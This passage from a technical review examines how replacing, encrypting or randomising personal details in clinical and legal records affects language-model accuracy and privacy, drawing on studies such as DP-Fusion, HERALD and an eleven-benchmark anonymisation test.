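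### The restoration table and how it fails

The restoration table for placeholders and surrogates has one row for each replaced detail, such as "Helen Strand → Ruth Lindqvist". The holder's software can restore the original only if the model copied the replacement exactly.

Models often don't repeat a surrogate (a made-up name that replaces the real one) exactly, so the program that restores the real names can miss it. If the surrogate is "Helen Strand", a summary may call the patient "Ms Strand" or "H. Strand", and a program that searches for the full name will miss both. In languages that inflect names, such as Finnish or Polish, the ending also changes with the grammar of the sentence. A doctor will notice a placeholder such as [PERSON-1] left in a letter, but may overlook a leftover surrogate because it looks like a real name.

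Adding shorter forms to the table fixes some of these errors and causes others. If "Strand" alone becomes "Lindqvist", then "a strand of suture" may become "a Lindqvist of suture" unless the program checks capitalization. The order of replacement matters too. Suppose the software has renamed Ruth as Helen and her daughter Karin as Ruth. A program that restores "Helen" to "Ruth" and then "Ruth" to "Karin" names both women Karin. Making all the replacements in a single pass prevents this.

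Values that the model calculates are harder to restore, because they were never in the table. If asked when the tenant must give notice, the model would count back six months from the invented date and answer 12 February 2031. The table has no row for that date, so the partner at the law firm reads a precise but wrong deadline. Shifting every date in a document by the same number of days solves this problem, because the program can shift any date in the answer back. Sums of money have no equally simple solution, because the model may add, halve or round them.

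PromptGraph restores a label only if its identifier is in the table and the label is consistent with the details stored there. If the model rewrites, invents or drops a label, the program leaves that item unresolved. This keeps a damaged label from putting the wrong name in the answer, but it does not recover the right one. The program also can't easily detect a harmful omission, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record's details.

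### Differential privacy and randomised response

None of the methods so far limits what an attacker with outside knowledge can work out. Differential privacy does, by adding randomness to the output. Take two versions of a record, D and D′, that differ only in the detail to be protected. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of such versions and every set S of possible outputs,

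Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If both are zero, the output is equally likely whichever version is true, so it reveals nothing about the detail. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, the output can change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most about 2.7. With ε = 10, that maximum is about 22,000.

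Randomised response is the simplest procedure that meets the definition. Survey researchers developed it so that people could answer embarrassing questions without exposing themselves. For a detail with k possible values, the procedure keeps the true value with probability

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. For the month of Ruth Lindqvist's admission, k is 12. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so the procedure keeps "March" with probability 7.39 ÷ 18.39, or about 40%. Each of the other months appears about 5.4% of the time. An attacker who had no idea of the month and reads "March" should now be 40% confident in it.

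The method works well for surveys, because analysts can correct for the known error rate across thousands of answers. But a discharge summary concerns one patient, and a month that is wrong 60% of the time is useless to her doctor. Privacy budgets also add up, so randomising ten details about the same patient separately, with ε = 2 for each, uses a total of 20.

Free text makes this much worse, because k is then the size of the vocabulary. To keep a word half the time and otherwise replace it with any other word from a 50,000-word vocabulary, the procedure needs ε = ln(49,999), or about 10.8, per word. Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by favouring replacements with similar meanings, but Grötzner and Tippe object that these still break the logic of a text. In a clinical note, "warfarin" might become "heparin", a different drug.

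### DP-Fusion: blending two predictions

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) randomises the words a model writes instead of the words in the record. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. In DP-FUSION, a model paraphrases the document, and the method limits how far the sensitive details can shift those probabilities.

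1. A tagging program on the holder's machine marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, such as people, dates and organisations.
2. The software makes a public version of the document, with underscores in place of every sensitive token, and one further version per group that reveals only that group. The number of underscores matches the number of hidden tokens, so the versions have equal length.
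3. For each token of the paraphrase, the model calculates the next-token probabilities from the public version and from each group's version.
4. For each group, the software blends the two sets of probabilities as λ × private + (1 − λ) × public. It searches for the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the blend within a set distance of the public probabilities. The distance is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
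5. The software averages the blends for all groups, draws the next token from the result, and returns to step 3 until the paraphrase is complete.

As a simplified example, suppose there is one group and only two possible next words, "March" and "spring". The model gives "March" a probability of 5% when it reads the public version and 90% when it reads the version with dates. With the strict limit of 0.01 that the researchers tested, the largest allowed λ is about 0.026, and the probability of "March" rises from 5% to 7%. With a limit of 0.1, it rises to 12%. With a limit of 5, λ reaches 1 and the model uses the date freely.

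The researchers tested the method with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked the personal details. Their attacker had the redacted judgment, the paraphrase and five candidates for the missing details, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also had a language model answer one four-option question per judgment, using a protected version of a short excerpt. The DP-Fusion figures below come from a faster variant that treats all sensitive tokens as one group.

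| Source of the paraphrase | Attacker picks the right candidate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 63% | 98% |
| Redacted text | 28% | 34% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 26% | 37% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.1 | 29% | 38% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 46% | 60% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 56% | 85% |

At strict privacy limits, DP-Fusion is barely distinguishable from paraphrasing the redacted text, since a gap of three or four correct answers out of 100 could easily be chance. At the settings that make the paraphrase useful, an attacker can learn most of what the unaltered text would reveal. The questions are a harsh test, however, because they ask for specific details, which the method often hides.

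The results look better on 181 medical case reports, where the tags covered 56% of the characters, so redaction removed much more. With a limit of 10, the paraphrase was nearly as close in meaning to the original as a paraphrase of the unaltered text was (similarity of 0.83 compared with 0.84). The attacker succeeded 17% of the time, down from 69% on the unaltered text. But it succeeded only 12% of the time on the redacted text, well below the 20% expected from guessing. An attack that does worse than guessing is a poor test of privacy, so the low figures for DP-Fusion are weak evidence that it protects records.

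The formal guarantee is also looser than it sounds. For the version with several groups, the average ε ranged from 16 at the strictest limit to 66 at a limit of 0.1, with δ = 0.001. Even ε = 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of nearly nine million. Part of ε comes from the accounting, because with the researchers' settings the formula adds ln(1/0.001), about 6.9, even if the paraphrase uses none of the private text. The measured attacks are therefore a better guide to the protection than ε.

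DP-Fusion clearly beats earlier differentially private methods for generating text. One of these, DP-Decoding, blends the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which inserts random words. DP-Fusion instead blends them with the probabilities the model produces from the redacted document, so the output stays readable.

DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only the tokens that the tagger marks. When an automatic tagger replaced the human annotations, the attacker's average success rose to 38% against DP-Fusion with a limit of 0.01 and to 51% against plain redaction. DP-Fusion also needs the model's full next-token probabilities and the unaltered record, so the record holder has to run the paraphrasing model itself.

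### HERALD: encrypting chosen words

*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HERALD, which encrypts the words that carry a clinical note's content and leaves its grammar readable, including words such as "with" and "while taking". It is designed to hide diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results as well as names and record numbers. A program trained on medical text finds the medical terms, and a grammar rule adds nouns and numbers the program may have missed.

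The software puts the text in lower case and reduces each word chosen for encryption to its dictionary form, so that "tumors" and "tumor" become the same word. It then encrypts the word with a secret key that stays with the hospital and puts markers around the result. The hospital can use the key to decrypt the words in an answer, so it needs no restoration table, but "tumors" comes back as "tumor".

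Encryption programs usually mix in a fresh random value, so encrypting the same word twice gives two different results. HERALD deliberately omits this value. Its encryption is deterministic, meaning that the output depends only on the word and the key, so "warfarin" becomes the same string in every note. If the string appears in hundreds of notes, a model can learn from context how it is used.

Anyone else who reads the notes can do the same. In the encrypted lease clause above, ⟨c8VnTe4⟩ appears both in the company's name and after "Mr", which reveals that the company and the man share a name. In a large set of notes, the most frequent string after "while taking" is probably a common drug. The researchers acknowledge that context and frequency can give words away. In their example, "The patient's HIV test came back positive", the other words still strongly hint at the kind of illness when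 "HIV" is hidden.

In a comparison of several ways of turning words into strings, format-preserving encryption and fuzzy hashing were among the best for accuracy. Format-preserving encryption produces a string of the same length as the word, while fuzzy hashing gives similar strings to similar words. Fuzzy hashing is a much weaker protection than encryption because it uses no key, so an attacker can apply it to a list of every drug name and look for matches.

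The main tests used multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedMCQA from India and MedQA-USMLE from the United States. The table gives the accuracy of one medical model, Llama-3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, with format-preserving encryption.

| Text given to the model | MedMCQA | MedQA-USMLE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Question partly encrypted, answer options readable | 66.4% | 49.7% |
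| Question and options partly encrypted | 57.0% | 39.3% |
| Question fully encrypted, options readable | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Question and options fully encrypted | 36.8% | 25.8% |

When only the chosen words are encrypted, the model scores 13 to 15 points higher than when the whole question is encrypted, but 7 to 10 points lower than with the unaltered text. If the options are partly encrypted too, the loss from the unaltered text grows to 17 to 19 points. Sheth and colleagues argue that leaving the options readable is realistic, because they contain general medical knowledge and nothing about the patient. But a clinical note does not come with four possible answers, one of them correct. In MedMCQA, the readable options helped so much that the model got more than half the questions right even with every word of the question encrypted.

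The loss grows with the share of words encrypted. In a separate test on MedMCQA, accuracy fell from 76.7% with unaltered text to 74.0% when the software encrypted a tenth of the tokens, and to 54.0% when it encrypted all of them. Accuracy also varied with the kinds of words encrypted. It was 70.2% with only common nouns encrypted, 68.1% with proper nouns and adjectives added, and 64.7% with verbs added as well.

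All of these scores depend on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on thousands of questions encrypted in the same way as the test questions. A commercial model without this training could connect ⟨R0mqXe2u⟩ with bleeding only through the readable words around it. Sheth and colleagues describe HERALD as compatible with models that a hospital can reach only over the internet. The software can send these models encrypted text, but the experiments do not show that they would answer well. Changing the key, a standard precaution, would replace every encrypted string and presumably require repeating the fine-tuning.

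Fine-tuning may also weaken privacy, because a model that answers questions about encrypted words more accurately has learned more about what they mean, and the provider may hold that model. The researchers found that an encrypted word's numerical representation in a model was closest to that of the original word in fewer than 0.2% of cases. That test treats words in isolation, so it does not measure what a persistent attacker could infer from thousands of notes.

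The added computing time is modest. Fine-tuning took 30% longer per pass through the data, and the typical time to answer a question rose by 15%, from 169 to 194 milliseconds. Format-preserving encryption makes the text 57% longer, and one of the older methods tested makes it about 180% longer.

### Running an open-weight model locally

Every method described so far leaves something for the provider to read. The remaining methods prevent this without removing or changing any of the text.

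The most direct way to protect a record is to run the model on the holder's own machines. This requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The record, the questions and the answers all stay in the building. The hospital or other holder has to buy and secure the hardware and keep the model up to date.

The small models in these studies need little hardware. In the HERALD tests, processing a batch of unaltered questions took about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good desktop card provides. Whether such a model is good enough depends on the task. Thareja and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, reading the original text, answered all 100 questions about short excerpts from court judgments, but those questions only asked which detail appeared in the excerpt. On the American medical exam questions, which require knowledge and multi-step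 reasoning, the five fine-tuned models in the HERALD study scored between 47% and 57%.

Some identifying details are also harder to remove than others. The local models that Albanese and colleagues used, with 7 and 20 billion parameters, caught nearly all the names, addresses and account numbers in their chats. Grötzner and Tippe concluded that models below 20 billion parameters could not yet reason well enough to remove indirect clues. They also found that success rose with the amount of reasoning text the model produced (a correlation of 0.985), so good sanitising takes computing power as well as a good model.

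HERALD should also be compared with local models. A hospital that can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on its own machines could score about 76% on unencrypted MedMCQA questions, compared with 66% on encrypted ones. Encryption is worthwhile if the provider's model outperforms the local one by more than encryption lowers its score, but the HERALD study tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Encryption may also be worthwhile if several hospitals want to train one model together. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a rare disease, where no single hospital has enough cases and the hospitals are not allowed to share their notes.

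### Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption

Confidential computing protects a record on a machine that the record's holder, such as a hospital, does not own. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the provider's staff and the machine's other software cannot read it. Before sending the record, the hospital's software requests an attestation, which identifies the program running inside the area and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the program is the expected one, the hospital's software encrypts the record so that only the isolated area can decrypt it.

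Inside the protected area the model reads ordinary text, so its answers should be as good as they would be elsewhere. Most of the extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves. The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. If the program writes the text to a log outside the area, the text is no longer protected. Researchers have also broken into such environments, for instance by timing the processor's operations or tampering with the memory hardware.

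Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the provider's machine, because the machine calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy example, the holder of the record encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. The provider multiplies 8 by 27 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The holder decrypts 18 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder again, which gives 6. The provider has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number or the result.

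Real schemes use far larger numbers, mix in random noise and allow addition as well as multiplication. A language model performs billions of these operations for each token it writes. Some of its steps are neither additions nor multiplications, so the software has to approximate them. The noise also grows with each operation, so the software must periodically run a slow procedure to reduce it. Sheth and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as typically orders of magnitude slower than ordinary processing, but they cite a 2016 paper, which is too old to show how slow it is for a language model today.

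## How much task performance is lost when records are altered

Before a hospital replaces names with labels in the text it sends a model, it needs to know how many more mistakes the model will make. The most direct test is to give the model the same tasks with the original text and with the altered text, then mark both sets of answers. This works best for tasks with a right answer, such as answering an exam question or finding the last day for giving notice under a lease. People or a second model can rate the quality of letters and summaries. ROUGE and BERTScore compare an answer with a reference text, so they show less directly whether the answer is right.

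### Losses on eleven benchmarks

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind. Five language models answered 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, both with the original text and with personal details replaced by numbered placeholders such as [LOC-1]. The tool that detected these details had a recall of about 91%. Software put the original details back into the answers before they were scored by each benchmark's usual method. Each cell in the table gives the score with the original text, then the score with placeholders. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

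| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Teuken-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.84, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.24, 0.21 | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.30, 0.29 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.01, 0.00 |
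| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.37, 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63, 0.55 | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.21, 0.18 |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.59 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 |
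| RGB (answering from retrieved passages) | 0.80, 0.32 | 0.82, 0.38 | 0.63, 0.39 | 0.69, 0.34 | 0.53, 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.45, 0.51 |
| WMT 2014 (English to German) | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Average | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.28, 0.26 |

Placeholders lowered scores by a few points on most benchmarks. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on MedQA, or one more wrong answer in every twenty, but from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB. RGB accounts for more than half of each model's total loss. Depending on the model, the average loss is 2.3 to 6.9 points with RGB and 0.3 to 3.2 points without it.

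RGB is also the benchmark closest to what a hospital or law firm would ask a model to do. The model receives several passages, some irrelevant, and has to find the answer in them. That answer is usually a name, a place or a date, which the tool hides. A model could in principle reply with the right label and leave the software to restore the original text, but the researchers did not establish why this failed so often.

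The number of hidden details does not explain the loss. Each MUSR question contains about 67 of them, nearly as many as the 79 in an RGB question, yet MUSR scores barely changed. However, the 67 are mostly repeated mentions of nine people, places and things, while an RGB question has 35 different ones to tell apart. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the loss and the number of details, repeated or distinct, but with only eleven benchmarks they could have detected only a strong one.

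The choice of replacement matters more on the stories in MUSR. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with a bare type label such as [CITY], and 0.52 with redaction. The paper gives both 0.70 and 0.73 as its score on the original text. Some of the stories are murder mysteries, and a model cannot work out who the murderer is if every suspect's name is replaced with the same blank. Part of the drop also comes from scoring, because software cannot turn a blank back into a name. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference, whether the notice was short or long.

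### Whether stronger models lose more

Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose more performance when records are altered, because they rely more on specific names and places. On average, Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points and GPT-4o mini lost 6.8, compared with 2.3 for Teuken-7B.

Much of that pattern is a floor effect, meaning that a model with a very low score can't drop much further. Teuken-7B scored 0.00 on ARC and 0.01 on HellaSwag with the original text. The models lost similar shares of their original scores, with 10% for Qwen2.5-72B, 11% for GPT-4o mini, and 8% to 9% for the other three. Gemma lost the most on MedQA, although its average score was the second lowest of the five. All five models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the ones that hospitals and firms would use now.

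In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much personal detail models could do without and still answer correctly. They used 218 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from CaseHOLD, a collection built from American court decisions. For each question, software could delete each personal detail, replace it with a broader term or leave it alone, and it searched for the most private version that a model still answered correctly five times out of five. GPT-5 could do without 97.1% of the details, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without only 32.1%.

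The models in between do not rank by strength. Qwen2.5-7B could do without 91.7% of the details and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without 79.5%. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly five times. This removes the floor effect, but the remaining questions are probably easy. The questions have also been public for years, and a model that memorized an answer in training can give it without the patient's details. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

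The two studies also altered the text differently. Deußer and colleagues hid everything the detector found, while Zhou and colleagues let the search keep whatever the model turned out to need. Together, the studies give a law firm no good reason to choose a weaker model in the hope of a smaller performance loss.

When a firm chooses between a strong outside model and a small local one, the final scores matter more than the losses from altering the text. Averaged over the eleven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.63 on text with placeholders, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B's 0.60 on the original text. On RGB, however, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 with the original passages, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.38 with the altered ones. A modest model on the firm's own machines may therefore be better at finding facts in a client's file than a stronger model given text with placeholders.

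### Masking words that identify nobody

Some of the measured loss comes from mistakes by the detector. In one ARC question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, so the model could no longer tell which body blocks which and chose the wrong answer. A MedQA question describes an infertile man with a history of chest infections and asks which class of protein is faulty. The tool replaced three of the four answer options with product labels, although a class of protein doesn't identify anyone. It also replaced "his wife" with an invented name, which removed the only indication that the two people were married.

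The model chose A, the only option it could still read, and received full marks, although the reference answer printed beside the example is C. If the scoring credits wrong answers, the MedQA row of the table is unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.91 is also surprisingly high, since fine-tuned models of about the same size scored between 47% and 57% on questions from that collection in the HERALD tests. The fall from 0.88 to 0.83 is best read as a rough estimate.

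In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) measured how often de-identification tools remove clinical content from real notes. They ran several tools on 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For three tools on each collection, they sampled 500 words or phrases that the tool had wrongly removed. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed clinically relevant information. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that multiplies the share of sampled removals that did so by the tool's total number of wrong removals.

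| Text and tool | Wrong removals in total | Share that changed clinical information | Clinical changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Letters, modified Deidentify | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| Letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
| Summaries, ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |
| Summaries, Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |

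On the letters, Llama 3.3 had the highest share of harmful removals, but it made so few wrong removals that it probably did the least damage. Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinical changes as high-impact. These include lost medicines, diagnoses and test results. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC notes, so its result on the summaries may overstate its performance.

Aghakasiri's team also checked an existing automatic measure, which compares the diagnosis codes predicted from a note before and after de-identification. It hardly tracked the manual judgements, with a correlation of −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on the summaries. The measure can miss the loss of details such as a patient's dose or family history, because removing them may not change any code.

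Newer detectors still make these mistakes. The best small model in *SHIELD* (Posada and Datta, 2026) has a precision of 0.89 on clinical notes, so about one removal in nine is wrong in some way. Software that uses placeholders can put a wrongly hidden test result back into the final answer, but the model has to reason without it.

### Leaving a detail out or inventing another

Even with a perfect detector, the record's holder must decide what to do with each detail it finds. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 384 chatbot prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, or replaced it with an invented one, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer both the original prompt and the altered one.

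A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored each response. The scale has no natural unit, so a fall of 14 points cannot be converted into a number of errors. Because the score reflects predicted preference, a fluent response with a wrong dose may still score well.

Among prompts that asked the model to carry out a specific task, removing health details barely changed the average score (+0.19). Replacing them with invented details lowered it by about 13.9, which was 14.04 points worse than removing them. This is probably because the model tailors its help to the false illness, whereas it gives general help when no illness is mentioned. Any surrogate that changes a diagnosis, drug or dose carries the same risk, but a false patient name does not.

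In personal conversations the order reversed. Removing health details lowered performance by 5.78 points and replacing them lowered it by about 4.1, probably because a sympathetic reply needs details to respond to. Invented sums of money also did slightly better than missing ones in problem-solving prompts, because the model could use them to show the method of calculation. A made-up rent can show a lawyer how to work out a rent increase, but the lawyer has to redo the calculation with the real rent to get the actual figure.

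The kind of detail removed mattered as much as the kind of request. For requests to carry out a task, removing social and relational information, such as who the people involved are to each other, lowered performance by 14.25 points. A letter to a landlord about a flatmate depends on that information, and a letter to a mother-in-law needs a different tone from one to an employer.

The +0.19 for health details does not mean that a hospital can safely delete them, because most of these prompts were everyday requests that mentioned an illness in passing, whereas a discharge summary is about the illness. An average of about zero can also combine prompts where the detail was vital, such as a request for a diabetic's meal plan, with many where it was a distraction.

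Liu and colleagues also removed details in pairs. For two details A and B, they calculated

interaction = change with both removed − (change with A removed + change with B removed).

A negative interaction means that removing both kinds of detail lowers performance more than the separate losses would suggest. The interaction between health details and interests and opinions was −6.05. This can happen when a model can infer the same fact from either detail. For example, a clotting test result called INR suggests that a patient takes warfarin, so a model might recognise the treatment from either the drug's name or the test result, but perhaps not when both are missing. A hospital that tests the removal of one kind of detail at a time could therefore underestimate the combined loss. The largest interaction reported, +47.8, is so much bigger than the single effects that it may rest on very few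 prompts.

Veilmind-4B, a local model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to keep, remove or replace each sensitive statement in a request according to what the user wants. In the mode that favours usefulness, a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated 86.8% of the answers as at least as good as the answers to the original prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had also produced Veilmind's training data, so it may favour Veilmind's style of editing. In the same mode, Veilmind-4B leaves unchanged about 63% of the statements it considers. In the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements were still in the text.

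Zhou and colleagues found that even strong models are poor at predicting which details a task needs. When asked to choose directly, the models mostly kept more detail than the search had shown to be necessary, and they tended to replace details with broader terms where deletion would have worked. The search cannot replace this judgement in daily use because it needs either the right answer or the model's answer to the unaltered prompt.

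### Places and dates in clinical notes

An older study, *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024), shows how replacing places and dates can cause a model to miss patients who need help. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find signs of unstable housing in 539 notes about pregnant women. The hospital group ran the model inside its own secure cloud. Annotators had labelled 223 of the notes as showing that the patient's housing was unstable at the time. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported recall and precision.

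| Version of the notes | Recall | Precision | Notes found, of 223 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.906 | 0.831 | 202 | 41 |
| De-identified, dates unchanged | 0.834 | 0.849 | 186 | 33 |
| Fully de-identified | 0.812 | 0.862 | 181 | 29 |

GPT-4 flagged fewer notes, both correctly and incorrectly, so recall fell and precision rose. F1, which combines the two, fell from 0.87 to 0.84. The hospital missed 21 more notes about women without secure housing and had 12 fewer false alarms. If a social worker checks every flagged note, the missed notes matter much more than the false alarms.

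The software had replaced some towns and counties with the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail. GPT-4 then sometimes misjudged the patient's housing or did not notice that the note mentioned it. Shifted dates also made some past problems look current. Leaving the dates unchanged recovered only five of the 21 missing notes, which suggests that the replaced place names caused most of the loss. Replacing each place with another of the same type, such as a town with another town, would have avoided the worst of these errors.

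The researchers attribute the small gain in precision to chance variation between runs, which could also explain some of the loss in recall. The labels are uncertain too. Where two annotators read the same note, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). GPT-4 still found more of the cases in the fully de-identified notes than the annotators had found in their first reading, when their recall was 0.718. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better when a town is missing from a note, but it would have no way to correct for a fictitious jail that the software inserted.

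### Contracts and immigration cases

There is less evidence from legal work. In *CON-QA*, Singh, Surya and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for answering questions about contracts and tested it with 1,000 questions drawn from a set of questions about 510 real contracts. A local model finds the relevant passages, and software replaces the names of people, companies and places with surrogates. GPT-4o mini then answers, and the software restores the original names. The surrogates change with each session, which makes it harder for the provider to link sessions.

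The answers scored 0.881 for correctness, which combines factual agreement with a reference answer and similarity to it. Singh and colleagues did not report a score for the same questions on unaltered contracts, so the utility loss is unknown. They attribute the shortfall from a perfect score mainly to summaries being longer than the brief reference answers, which may be right. GPT-4o mini also wrote the reference answers, so the score partly measures the model's consistency with itself.

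The measure of restored names, which includes a comparison with answers produced without the privacy steps, came to 0.988. If each name had an independent 98.8% chance of being restored correctly, about 6% of answers with five names would have at least one wrong or missing. Two legal experts rated 30 sets of questions and answers, giving an overall score of 91.66%, and eight data scientists gave 85.83%. These ratings are more useful than an automatic score, but 30 answers is a small sample, and there is no expert score for the unaltered contracts to compare with.

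The questions in this test are about what a contract says, but a surrogate can do more damage when the question is how the law applies to the contract. Suppose an employment contract is subject to California law, which makes most non-compete clauses void, and the software changes California to Texas, where courts can enforce reasonable ones. The model correctly explains that the clause may be enforceable in Texas. The software then restores the original name, and the lawyer reads that the clause may be enforceable in California.

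Immigration law poses the same problem with nationality. In *LegalGuardian*, Demir, Otal and Canbaz (2025) used numbered placeholders to replace details in 50 invented immigration prompts, including names, case numbers, nationalities, dates and locations. A client's nationality can determine which visas are open to them, and an asylum claim depends on conditions in a particular country. A model given [NATIONALITY-1] can outline an asylum statement but cannot assess how strong the claim is.

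This loss might not show up in the researchers' test. They compared answers to the masked prompts, after restoring the masked details, with answers to the original prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.98 with one detector and 0.97 with another. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in a numerical representation of their meaning, with a maximum of 1. Two letters about the same visa application will score high even if one gives the wrong deadline. No lawyer rated the answers, and the test used a local model, Qwen2.5-14B, instead of the outside provider's model.

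Missed details can also raise the similarity, because a prompt that the software barely changes will produce an answer close to the original one. That similarity counts as good utility even though the privacy step has partly failed. The two detectors found only 72% and 77% of people's names, so many prompts still contained names that the software was supposed to hide. The detector with the lower overall recall (88% compared with 94%) had the higher similarity.

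### Altering the documents or only the answer

Many firms will not send a whole file with each question. In a retrieval pipeline, software searches a store of documents and gives the model only the relevant passages. In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) asked whether it is better to anonymise the stored documents or the finished answer. They had GPT-4o mini summarise each of 300 news articles, 300 emails from the energy company Enron and 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

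When details were deleted from the court cases before summarization, the summaries had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.50 with summaries of the original documents. Deleting the details from the finished summaries instead raised the overlap to 0.96, but it also raised leakage from 40 to 57 on a judge model's scale of 0 to 100. Replacing the details with realistic surrogates after summarization rather than before raised the overlap from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowered leakage from 34 to 26.

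The score of 0.96 was almost guaranteed to be high, because removing a few names from a finished summary leaves the rest unchanged. A model can state the same facts in different words, so the score of 0.50 does not mean that the summaries lost half their value. Bodea and colleagues did not check whether the summaries were correct.

The two positions also protect against different people. If the software cleans only the answer, the provider still receives the original passages. That can suit a hospital that runs the model itself and wants to share summaries with outsiders, but it doesn't help a firm that wants to keep its documents from the provider.

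One trade-off figure combines both measures by dividing 1 minus the leakage by 1 minus the average similarity. The result depends heavily on the denominator. On the news articles, a method that swaps words at random scored 13.43 at its most lenient setting, with a leakage of 53 out of 100. Plain deletion scored 5.70 with a leakage of 23. The first method scored higher because it changed the summaries so little that the denominator was only 0.035. A hospital that ranked these two methods by this figure would choose the one that leaks more than twice as much.

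### Details that a task cannot do without

Laws and detection tools sort details by how well they identify someone, but a task needs them for other reasons. In the euro question from MMLU-Pro, the exchange rate was 1.36 dollars one day and 1.40 the next. Deußer and colleagues show that when labels replaced the figures, a model correctly stated that a euro now cost more dollars, then concluded that the euro had fallen. Replacing two rent figures in a lease with labels also hides which is higher. The table below applies this to some tasks in hospitals and law firms.

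| Task | Details that are part of the content | Alteration that spoils the answer | Alteration that may preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Dates, doses, who looks after the patient | Blank dates, invented doses, a name in place of "his wife" | Shift every date by the same number of days; leave doses and words such as "daughter" |
| Finding patients with unstable housing | The kind of place, and whether the problem is over | A jail or clinic in place of a town | Another town; shift all dates together |
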